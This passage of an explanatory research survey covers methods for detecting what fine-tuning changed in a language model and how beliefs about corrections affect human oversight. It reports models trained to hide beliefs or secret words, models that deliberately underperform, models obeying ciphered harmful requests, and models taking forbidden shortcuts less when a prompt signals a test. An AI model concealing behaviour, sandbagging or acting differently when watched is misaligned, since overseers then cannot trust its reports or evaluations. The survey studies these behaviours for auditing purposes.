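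The effect of the engineer's correction could go unnoticed in the same way. If one general request in 1,000 calls for a report with measurements, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the sample contains one or two, the differences would probably be too few to form a group. The developer could then truthfully say that it found no change of units across 1,000 general requests, but not that the correction had no effect.

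When the correction is known, an easy remedy is to add requests that call for it, as Kempf and colleagues suggest for changes that are subtle or specific to one field. The shop would then learn both that the model now assumes its customers are women and that the answers got worse.

### Reading the scores behind the words

Training can change a model without visibly changing its answers. At each step of writing, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next. A token's score can rise a good deal while the token stays too unlikely to appear. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, therefore compare the scores themselves:

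change in score = token's score in the new version − its score in the old version

If the other scores stay the same, a rise of 2 in a token's score multiplies its odds by e², about 7.4. For example, the chance that "metres" comes next at some point in a text might rise from 0.1% to 0.7%. Someone who had the new version continue the text from that point 30 times would still have an 80% chance of never seeing the word there, but comparing the two versions' scores once would show the change.

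Diff Mining runs both versions of the model on the same ordinary web pages, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after training. It then keeps the 100 tokens recorded most often. If the training documents were about baking, "cake" may rank near the top even though the web pages have nothing to do with food.

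A variant of the method sorts the tokens into groups that tend to rise together. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about cakes and computer code, it produced one group of baking words and one of coding words. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. So even an accurate list can mix what the developer meant to teach with incidental features of the documents' formatting.

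A harder test used a model that researchers had given 52 false beliefs about the preferences of AI reward models, which score another model's answers during training. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The researchers had then trained the model to conceal these beliefs. In an earlier competition to uncover them, some teams failed after tens of hours of work. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs in one pass, including "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements.

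That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they matched words to it. Some of the matched words, such as "math" and "population", are so general that an investigator without the list might well have ignored them. The text given to the models also mattered. Colour words appeared when it was Spanish or multilingual, which fits a belief about colour words in Spanish answers.

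Such a list is at most weak evidence about a correction. From the word "chocolate", a developer can't tell whether the model adds chocolate to recipes, avoids it or has merely read about it. The ranking also covers only scores that rose. If a correction was meant to stop the model from doing something, such as using emojis, the clearest sign might be among the scores that fell. A developer could look for it by reversing the subtraction.

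Comparing commercial models may reveal less interesting differences. Kempf and colleagues used a different measure to find the places where next-token probabilities diverged most. Their examples from the two Gemini versions show little more than formatting differences, such as whether an equation has one dollar sign or two around it. They had the probabilities of only the top 20 tokens at each place, so this was not a test of Diff Mining.

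### Traces inside the model

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, they differ with every text. Minder and colleagues compare the activations of the old and new versions as both read the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the five positions, they calculate

trace = average of (activation in the new version − activation in the old version)

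They interpret the trace in two main ways. They insert it into a model in place of a word and record which words the model then predicts. They also scale it up and add it to the new version's activations while that version answers an ordinary request, which exaggerates what the training added. When they did this to the model trained on numbers and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

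Minder and colleagues tested whether the traces were informative by giving them to an AI agent and asking it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. The 33 test models included some trained on false facts and some trained to hide a secret word. Another language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent received | Requests it could send to both versions | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
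|---|---|---|---|
| **Traces** | None | 82% | 24% |
| **Traces** | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| **Ordinary answers only** | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires little. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the agent earned it by naming baking as the topic, without identifying any of the facts. Similarly, a trace of the engineer's correction might show that training involved units of measurement, but not whether the model learned to prefer metres or feet.

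The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by making cake-related words more likely in all text, whatever the topic. Minder and colleagues tested this by taking the part of the new version's activations that lay along the trace and replacing it with the same part of the old version's. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of unrelated text got better in two of them.

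When the researchers mixed in one unrelated text for every ten training documents, the traces weakened considerably, and with equal amounts the agents no longer reliably averaged above 2. Kocher and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to twice as much unrelated text as training text, and Diff Mining did better than the traces at every ratio. A commercial update dilutes one person's correction far more than either test did, because it includes millions of other examples on every subject. Minder and colleagues found minimal traces or none when they examined the broad training that turns a model into a chatbot.

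### Putting the differences into words

A method from Anthropic turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models as a pair. A verbalizer receives an activation and describes it in words. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce

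error = average of ‖original activation − rebuilt activation‖²

so the description has to carry information about the activation. It doesn't have to be true in every detail. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may claim that the text mentions a particular king when it doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and putting more trust in claims that recur over neighbouring tokens.

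The method helped researchers explain an error in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English requests in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it wrote anything in it. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the requests into English but not the answers. The developer already had this data, but needed the descriptions to know what to look for.

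Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the descriptions become more informative as training improves the verbalizer and reconstructor. But Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that under the standard training recipe the descriptions also gain more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that long training can make the autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks. The last two papers both propose changes that reduce the false claims.

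These studies describe one model at a time. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead gave the verbalizer the difference between two versions' activations. They used models trained to conceal a secret word, 20 for each of four original models. For most of these trained models, a description of the difference contained the word. The tokens before the user's message were usually the best places to look, so the method needed neither a clever question nor an answer from the model. Some successes were accidental, because the verbalizer tended to mention "book" and "song" regardless of the model.

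The verbalizer did less well on the kind of harmful advice that Kempf and colleagues' methods had found. On three models that gave such advice, an agent that read the verbalizer's descriptions averaged a grade of 2.67 out of 5. It averaged 3.55 with Minder and colleagues' traces and 3.18 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. An agent that could only chat with the two versions of each model averaged 1.80. The verbalizer usually opened with a remark about format, such as "Blog-style article tone", and the agent treated this as the main finding because it kept recurring.

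Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested whether a verbalizer trained for the original model still works on later versions. It mostly did after light fine-tuning, though less well for the largest model. It was useless on a version trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. A developer might therefore have to train a new verbalizer after a big update, when there are the most changes to describe.

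### From test models to real updates

Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers altered on purpose, so that they would know what had changed. These models are convenient for comparing methods, but the changes are unusually easy to find because the training pushes in one direction. Minder and colleagues warn against treating them as stand-ins for ordinary training. A method that works on them may not be able to find one correction in a commercial update.

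A comparison can also show differences that don't exist. Some researchers use sparse autoencoders or similar tools on both models' activations to look for features that only one version has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which such features disappeared when researchers changed how they trained the tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the related difficulty of showing that a feature of the new version comes from the fine-tuning at all. One remedy is to retrain the tool in stages, introducing the new data and the new model separately, to see which one produces the feature.

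All these methods need the model from both before and after training. An engineer who saved some old answers can compare them with new ones, but nobody outside the company can send new requests to a version it has withdrawn. If a model's weights are secret, only the company and people it gives access to can compare activations, so the person who gave the correction has to rely on the company's account of what it found. Training an adapter so that the model describes its own changes also requires access to the weights.

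### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it appears to recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

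The effect doesn't always make a model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

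The worst case for model diffing is a new version that reacts to signs of testing when the old one doesn't. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) measured how often two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable took a forbidden shortcut in one programming task. Some prompts began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

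| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Fable 5.1** | 57% | 53% |
| **Fable 5.2** | 34% | 7% |
| **Apparent improvement** | 23 points | 46 points |

This result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it is correct, a developer who had trained the model on complaints about shortcuts could report twice the improvement just by mentioning the benchmark.

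Diff Mining and the activation traces are probably less exposed to this problem, because the models only process ordinary web pages and aren't given a task on which they could behave well. Verbalizers may be able to detect the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers' descriptions mentioned a suspected test more often for test conversations than for real ones, including cases where the model had written nothing about a test. A developer could run that check on both versions of a model before attributing the difference between them to a correction.

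## Can a language model report what it learned?

A developer who has both versions of a model can compare their answers or activations, but asking the new version what it learned would be quicker. By default, its answer is about as unreliable as a chatbot's promise to remember. Several research groups have therefore trained models to answer this question. They used models they had altered themselves, so they knew the right answers.

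### Answers without special training

Language models can sometimes correctly report what they learned without being trained to make such reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without naming it. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could then state, "The code I write is insecure".

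Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found that fine-tuning a single tiny adapter, or set of extra weights, was enough for a model to describe itself accurately. But the ability was specific to a domain, so a model that correctly describes one thing it learned may be wrong about another.

Direct questions did much worse in a larger test. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 100 copies of each of five small models to be fans of different topics, then asked each copy, "What topic were you trained on?" Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the averages were between 1.1 and 1.2.

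That test was hard because the copies had learned to mention their topic only after a secret code. When the researchers put the code before the question, the average grades rose to between 2.8 and 4.1. But in a second test, copies of two models had learned about a news event without a secret code, and every direct answer still got the lowest grade.

### Training one adapter to describe many changes

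Goel and colleagues' own method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, works like this:

1. Pick a topic, such as Harry Potter, and have a language model answer a few hundred everyday questions as a fan of it.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on those answers.
3. Repeat this with thousands of other topics. Each copy now has a known answer to the question about its training.
4. Train a single adapter that makes every copy give its own right answer when attached to it. The copies themselves stay as they are.
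5. Attach the adapter to a copy whose topic it has never met, and ask the same question.

The fourth step adjusts the adapter to reduce

loss(A) = average over all copies of −log P(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ + A)

where Mᵢ is a fine-tuned copy, A is the adapter, qᵢ is the question and yᵢ is the right answer. P is the probability that the copy gives that answer with the adapter attached. In words, one adapter has to make the right description likely for every copy. Since the question is always the same, only the copy's altered weights can indicate which answer is right.

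For the Harry Potter copy, the training pair is the question "What topic have you been trained on?" and the answer "Harry Potter". If the copy with the adapter gives that answer with a probability of 0.02, the pair contributes −ln 0.02 = 3.9 to the average. Once the probability reaches 0.9, the pair contributes only 0.1.

For the hidden topics, Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. One test copy answered a question about language models by comparing them to basketball stars, but only if the message began with the right code. For learned facts, they fine-tuned each copy on 100 news stories that all expanded on one invented headline without containing it, and the adapter had to produce the headline. It trained on 8,760 copies, with another 100 for testing. These are the average grades for one model, Gemma 3 4B:

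| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| **One direct question** | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| **Twenty questions** | 1.55 | 2.25 |
| **Reading what the copy writes** | 4.62 | 4.11 |
| **Adapter trained for this test** | 4.82 | 4.56 |
| **Adapter trained for the other test** | 1.16 | 1.08 |

In the third row, another language model guessed the topic from 20 answers given after the secret code, or summarised one news story that the copy had written. This worked nearly as well as the adapter, so the adapter is most useful when nobody knows how to bring out the behaviour.

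The last row is the most discouraging because each adapter was useless for the other's kind of change, even though both kinds were simple and both adapters were for the same original model. Goel and colleagues blame the narrow training data.

A report can get a fairly good grade and still contain a serious mistake. One headline was about officials spending library renovation money on road repairs, which delayed literacy projects. In the adapter's version, which got a 3, officials had delayed the road repairs. Someone who had corrected a model about those repairs would want to know that the report had it backwards.

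The researchers also trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 codes right for any of the five models, which is no better than guessing. This could be a problem for corrections with conditions. If the engineer had asked for metric units except for American clients, an adapter might report the units and miss the exception, though nobody has tested a case like that.

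Most of these copies differed from the original only by a small adapter. When fine-tuning changed all the weights instead, the average grade for hidden topics was still 4.58 for Gemma 3 4B but only 2.75 for Qwen3-4B.

### A second stage against invented reports

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a wider range of changes. The main adapter was trained on about 600 fine-tuned copies of the model in six categories. Some copies had an odd habit, such as bringing up tidal pools in any context. Others always followed a crude rule, such as choosing the cheapest home, and others played a harmful role.

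The first stage has the same objective as Diff Interpretation Tuning, but uses many different questions and full-sentence answers. For a copy that plays down the danger of fire, the question might be "Which potentially harmful tendency is most characteristic of how you operate?" and the right answer would be "I downplay fire risks to cause harm".

An adapter trained only this way often invents behaviours. For the second stage, the researchers set aside a tenth of the copies, collected the adapter's reports on them and had a language model grade each report from 1 to 10. They then formed pairs in which the better report scored at least 7 and the worse one at least 2 points less. In other pairs, the better report was the true description and the worse one described an unrelated behaviour. The adapter trained on these pairs with a standard method called direct preference optimisation, which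 reduces

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the better report − gain of the worse report))

A report's gain is how much its log-probability has risen since the first stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference between the two gains. At the start both gains are zero, so the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. The loss falls as the adapter makes the better report more likely relative to the worse one.

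The second stage made the adapter's reports correct more often, on both familiar and unfamiliar models. Shenoy and colleagues think this is because it suppresses made-up reports. But the comparison used models that had something to report, so it doesn't show whether the adapter got better at reporting nothing when there was nothing to find.

They then tried the adapters on models that other researchers had altered, or that they had altered themselves in a very different way:

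| Models tested | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **56 models trained to hide a worrying behaviour (AuditBench)** | One right guess out of ten, by an AI agent using the adapter | 59%, compared with 53% for the next best tool |
| **9 models that obey harmful requests written in cipher** | One right guess out of five | 58% |
| **A model with 52 hidden habits** | Habits admitted over 100 questions | 16, compared with 2 without the adapter |
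| **2 models that underperform on purpose** | Any claim of deliberate underperformance | 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for models that don't do this |

The first two results are weaker than they sound, because an investigator would still have to work out which guess was right. In one successful run on the cipher models, the first of the five guesses was that the model played down medical emergencies, which Shenoy and colleagues identify as a false claim the adapter often produces. The second guess was right. It said the model follows requests without question, but it did not mention the cipher.

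The 15.8% in the last row is the rate of only one kind of false report. The researchers also applied the adapter to the original model, before any fine-tuning. Many of the behaviours it reported came from the adapter's training set and were not real properties of the model. They call the false positive rate in this case high but don't give a figure.

Unfamiliar changes remained difficult to report. In an experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, adding categories to the training raised the share of correct reports from 20.5% to 64.4% on new behaviours of familiar kinds. But on AuditBench, the share rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and levelled off as more were added.

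A model's report of "what I learned" may also accurately describe something the model did before the correction. Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on copies of a model that already had a hidden behaviour, and the adapter reported that behaviour in 8% to 10% of its answers, although nobody had trained it to. The developer could check for this by asking the old version the same question.

### Changes that nobody trained in on purpose

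In all these tests, researchers trained a chosen behaviour into a model and then looked for it. Ordinary fine-tuning also has side effects, such as making a model more willing to help with harmful requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can report these side effects. They downloaded 213 published fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, made for many purposes, including medical questions and translation.

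The researchers gave each version 1,523 requests from safety tests in 13 categories, such as fraud or malware. A language model scored every answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. For each category,

shift = average score of the fine-tuned version − average score of the original

A shift of 0.08 or more was labeled "riskier", −0.08 or less "safer", and anything in between "largely unchanged". The adapter was trained on questions such as whether the model had become more or less cautious about malware, with the label from the measured shift as the correct answer.

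Yoshida and colleagues compared an ordinary adapter with one they designed. Theirs receives the original model's signal and the change due to fine-tuning as separate inputs, so it can use the change directly. The table shows how often each adapter gave the right direction, first for Qwen and then for Gemma.

| What was new to the adapter | Always giving the commonest label | Ordinary adapter | New design |
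|---|---|---|---|
| **The model** | 64.6%, 53.7% | 71.6%, 52.7% | 72.6%, 60.6% |
| **The category** | 43.7%, 45.0% | 62.1%, 60.9% | 66.9%, 61.2% |
| **Both** | 48.4%, 51.0% | 47.0%, 43.6% | 56.3%, 51.9% |

The bottom row is closest to the situation of a developer checking a new version for a new concern. There, the ordinary adapter did worse than a program that always gives the most common label. The new design did better with Qwen, but its lead amounts to only about four of 48 combinations (12 versions and four categories). With Gemma, it was less than one point ahead. On a stricter score that gives the three labels equal weight, the new design with Gemma scored 26.3, lower than random guessing (31.3), which suggests that it mostly repeated one label.

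In the hardest test, the fine-tuned versions without an adapter gave the right direction in 22.3% of cases for Qwen and 31.8% for Gemma, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. They scored this low partly because the scoring program rejected any answer that didn't contain exactly one of five set phrases, which these versions had not been trained to use.

A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity did about as well as the adapters overall, and better when only the category was new. But it can output only a label, while an adapter can also describe a change in sentences. Both kinds of adapter wrote much better descriptions than the fine-tuned versions did on their own.

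### Stretching a limited supply of examples

If narrow training data is the problem, more fine-tuned models should help, but each one takes work to make. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, create extra ones by averaging the weights of two existing models:

merged model = λ × first model + (1 − λ) × second model

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A merged model tends to show some of both behaviours. For example, one model wrote in metaphors about frozen lakes and statues, and another always mentioned somebody whose surname begins with M. The right answer for the merged model was a sentence describing both habits. From 520 models, the researchers got 16,778 merged ones with descriptions.

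The adapter soon memorised its training examples and stopped improving when it was trained without the merged models. With them, the share of AuditBench answers that pointed to the hidden behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points. Boëlle and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from roughly 15% to 20%. These are shares of single answers from a 14-billion-weight model, so they aren't comparable with the 59% that Shenoy and colleagues' agent achieved with ten guesses and a larger model.

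The gain almost disappeared on the hardest quarter of AuditBench, where it was 0.36 points. Those models had learned their behaviour from documents and were then trained not to confess it, using the more effective of two methods. Averaging can only recombine behaviours already in the collection, so it doesn't remove the need for new kinds of examples.

### Can a model report that it learned nothing?

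For someone who gave a correction, "I didn't learn that" would often be the most useful answer, but Diff Interpretation Tuning can't be relied on to give it. The question is worded as if there was a topic, and every copy used in training had one, so the adapter was never trained on a case where the right answer was "none".

Introspection adapters could also report behaviour that a model doesn't show. Some of the copies used to train them never displayed the intended behaviour when the researchers tested them. The researchers kept those copies because removing them made little difference to the results, so the adapter still learned to report the behaviour. An adapter trained this way could report "I use metric units" about a model that had been trained on the engineer's correction but still wrote in feet.

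If a model doesn't report a change, that doesn't prove much either. On AuditBench, Shenoy and colleagues' adapter never gave a correct description for 6 of the 56 models. If the engineer's correction were among the changes an adapter misses, asking again wouldn't help.

Asking directly about one behaviour is more promising. Shenoy and colleagues trained a variant on yes/no questions, such as whether the model has a particular behaviour, and it was right more than 90% of the time. But a "no" could still easily be wrong. Suppose a company checks 100 corrections, of which the model learned 90, and the adapter is right 90% of the time whether or not a correction was learned. It answers "no" for 9 of the 10 that failed, but also for 9 of the 90 that succeeded, so half of its 18 noes are wrong. Requesting the tunnel report and looking at the units would be a better check, and the company could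 use the adapter to decide which corrections to check first.

Yoshida and colleagues' adapters can output "largely unchanged", but the reported accuracy figures combine all three labels. "Largely unchanged" also describes a whole category of harmful requests. A model could be "largely unchanged" on fraud and still have learned something from a particular correction about it.

None of these papers reports a test with people who had given a model feedback. Language models did nearly all the grading. Boëlle and colleagues graded 100 of the AuditBench answers themselves and agreed with the language model's grade on 89, which supports the scores but doesn't show what users would think of the reports.

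For the longer reports in Yoshida and colleagues' study, a language model wrote the training examples by comparing answers from before and after fine-tuning. It was told to write as "I" and never to mention the comparison or the evidence. The adapter learned to write the same way, so a reader could mistake an unreliable guess for first-hand knowledge. A useful experiment would show such a report to some of the people who had corrected a model, show the others nothing, and ask both groups to predict what the model will do next.

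## Do mistaken beliefs about a correction make oversight worse?

How closely people watch a system depends partly on what they expect it to do next. An engineer who must approve 1,000 reports but has time to read only some has to decide how many to open, based partly on what they think last month's correction did.

People who believe a correction worked have reason to check less, and no reason to correct the same error again. If they believe the system ignored it, they may stop giving feedback or abandon a system that has improved. Some users of the companion chatbot that tried to read their emotions said they had eventually stopped correcting it. People can also persist too long with feedback, like the teachers who kept giving examples to a learner that couldn't take shape into account.

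People may check an AI less once they believe a problem has been fixed. This is mostly an inference from how people with limited time would sensibly behave, but the harm it could do is easy to work out.

### How an imagined fix lets errors through

Suppose 10% of the 1,000 reports contain an error, and the engineer checks half of them, chosen at random. If the engineer catches every error in the reports they check, then

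missed errors = reports × error rate × (1 − share checked)

which gives 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50. The engineer then corrects the assistant, believes that the error rate has dropped to 2%, and cuts checking to a tenth. In fact the rate hasn't changed.

| | Before the correction | What the engineer expects afterwards | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports with an error** | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| **Reports checked** | 500 | 100 | 100 |
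| **Errors caught** | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| **Errors missed** | 50 | 18 | 90 |

Missed errors rise from 50 to 90. Checking less was a good decision given what the engineer believed, because they expected to miss fewer errors with a fifth of the work. Telling the engineer to be more careful would therefore be less useful than showing them the real error rate.

The 100 remaining checks could also reveal the mistake. If the error rate really were 2%, fewer than one in 10,000 such samples would contain ten or more errors. But the engineer has to keep count, and the evidence builds up more slowly because the engineer now catches an average of one error per 100 reports instead of one per 20. An engineer who stopped looking for wrong units would get no evidence.

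The opposite mistake mainly takes extra time. If the rate really has fallen to 2% but the engineer still checks half the reports, they catch 10 of the 20 errors. Checking a tenth would catch two, so the other 400 checks prevent eight errors, which may be worth the time for bridges. Giving up on the assistant could be worse. If the engineer wrote the reports by hand and made errors in 5% of them, 50 would be faulty, compared with 18 if they used the improved assistant and checked a tenth of its reports.

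### How a better model can make a worse team

The calculation treats all errors alike, but people who know a system well learn where it fails and check there. An update can cause trouble even if it reduces the number of errors, because the remaining ones may be in places people have learned to trust.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if it doesn't break what people have come to rely on. Their measure is

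compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

The invented update fixed 80 of an assistant's 1,000 reports and spoiled 30. Of the 900 reports that were right before the update, 870 stayed right, which gives a compatibility of 97%. But 30 of the 50 errors after the update are new, so that figure sounds more reassuring than it should.

Bansal and colleagues' shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes an experiment on Mechanical Turk. Workers judged whether 150 objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, because the researchers had assigned the right answers at random, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong, for example about every blue square. Workers earned 4 cents if they accepted Marvin's advice and it was right, and lost 16 cents if it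 was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing.

Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the new version made errors only where the old one had, while for others it also made new ones.

The payments show why this matters. Take a worker who has learned exactly which 20 of every 100 objects Marvin gets wrong, and who sticks to the same habits after the update:

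| | Marvin's accuracy | Compatibility | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the update** | 80% | – | $3.20 |
| **Update with no new errors** | 85% | 100% | $3.20 |
| **Update where all 15 errors are new** | 85% | 81% | $0.20 |

In the last row, the worker accepts 80 answers, of which 65 are right and 15 wrong, and so earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. Accepting every answer would have earned a dollar. This row is an extreme case calculated from the payments, but in the experiment, too, teams whose update introduced new errors did worse than teams that kept the less accurate Marvin. Compatible updates improved performance.

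The workers saw the result of every decision, and their performance settled again once they had learned the new pattern. An engineer who learns months later that a measurement was wrong would presumably take much longer to adjust.

Ordinary retraining can produce quite incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later versions were better overall in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. The researchers propose adding a penalty to the training objective:

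new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version less likely to break what already worked. Some extra compatibility caused little loss of accuracy, but increasing it further eventually made the classifier less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes adapting the penalty to individual users, since people rely on a system in different cases.

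Nobody in the Marvin experiment had corrected the AI. People who have corrected an AI may be especially likely to miss new errors, because they expect only the thing they complained about to change. The engineer would check the units in the next report but might not check the load table. This is an inference, though it fits the gridworld study, where people who saw only the board they had corrected usually kept harmful updates.

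### Promises, notices and visible learning

Companies can also affect trust by what they say after an error. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, compared four messages: an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, and a new message saying that the model behind the AI had been updated. The first three came from research on robots, which had borrowed them from studies of trust between people. The robot results may not apply to text on a screen, because most of those experiments used tasks where people could easily see how accurate the robot was, and because a robot's physical presence and facial expressions can also affect trust.

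The researchers had 300 people judge a simulated AI's identifications of either shapes or animals. Some items were familiar, such as a cat, and others obscure, such as a markhor, a kind of wild goat. The AI was right in 80% of the first ten trials, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, each participant saw one of the messages or none.

The AI recovered equally well whichever message people saw, but the recovery of their trust varied with the message. The table compares each group's trust at the end, on a seven-point scale, with that of people who saw no message. The figures are calculated from the differences between groups that Pareek and colleagues report.

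| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| **The model has been updated** | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| **Apology** | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| **Promise to do better** | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Denial** | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Only the update notice had a significant effect on trust compared with no message. It raised trust above its level before the errors, although the AI was no more accurate than it was then. Participants doubted that an AI could make a promise, which may be why the promise had no significant effect.

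A chatbot's "I'll use metric units from now on" could be more persuasive than that promise, because it comes in a conversation and usually follows a visibly corrected answer. If Pareek and colleagues' result does apply to chatbots, a software notice that the assistant has been updated would affect trust much more than the chatbot's own assurance. A company would need to be especially careful about when it displays such a notice.

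The experiment didn't test the case that matters most for an imagined update, in which people see the notice but the AI stays bad. Some of them would no doubt notice when it called a cat a dog. They would have more trouble spotting errors on the obscure items, where participants judged the AI correctly only about half the time. Participants judged its answers on those items partly by the answers they could check. The odds that they agreed with the AI about an obscure item were about 1.6 times higher if it had just got a familiar one right. Similarly, an engineer who sees that the assistant now writes "metres" might put more trust in a stress calculation that they can't easily verify.

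People may also regain trust in a system by watching it improve. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it outperforms a human. One proposed explanation is that people think humans learn from their mistakes and algorithms don't. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 452 people, who made forecasts for a possible bonus and decided how far to follow an adviser. Participants relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers whose performance they hadn't seen. They relied less on the algorithm after seeing it make errors, but this effect disappeared when they could see that it was able to learn.

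The explanation is hard to reconcile with the email-sorting experiment, in which many people expected a classifier to improve without any feedback. Perhaps people assume at first that programs learn and stop assuming it when they see the same kind of error again, but neither experiment tested this.

Berger and colleagues' result is encouraging for someone who wants people to use good algorithms, but whether it is encouraging for oversight depends on whether the learning is real. People also taught robots differently when the robots' scripted gaze made them seem to adapt, so staged learning might restore reliance just as well.

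### Revising a belief as results come in

Wrongly believing that an AI has been fixed does less harm if people soon revise the belief. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how fast people revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy. In the study, 240 Americans used a simulated assistant for grammar, where it was right 30% of the time, travel plans (60%) and questions about pictures (90%), with ten trials of each. In each trial, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

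The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which here gives

new belief = (S × old belief + right answers seen) ÷ (S + answers seen)

where S is how firmly the person holds the old belief, measured as a number of imaginary past answers. On average, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule requires.

Suppose S is 50 for the engineer who believes that 98% of reports are now right. If the engineer checks 100 reports and finds 10 errors, the rule gives (49 + 90) ÷ 150 = 92.7%, or a believed error rate of 7.3%. An engineer who moved half as far would believe the error rate was 4.7%, less than half the true rate, and might keep checking too little.

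That average combines two kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change at all after feedback. The ones that did change moved almost as far as Bayes' rule requires. An unchanged estimate doesn't prove an unchanged belief, since people may not bother to move a slider by two points. But by the end of a task, people who never changed any estimate were an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's real accuracy, compared with 21.1 for the others.

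Beliefs also carried over between tasks. People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with one about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since a system that is good at one task may well be good at another. The carryover still suggests that a belief about one correction could spread to work the correction did not affect.

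These beliefs were associated with whether people let the AI answer. Among people equally confident in their own ability, those whose estimates were 10 points higher had about 21% higher odds of letting it answer. The researchers measured beliefs but didn't manipulate them, so something else could have influenced both the beliefs and the choice.

All these participants saw the right answer every time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people don't. Students answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. With some students, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, and with others, it argued for a wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

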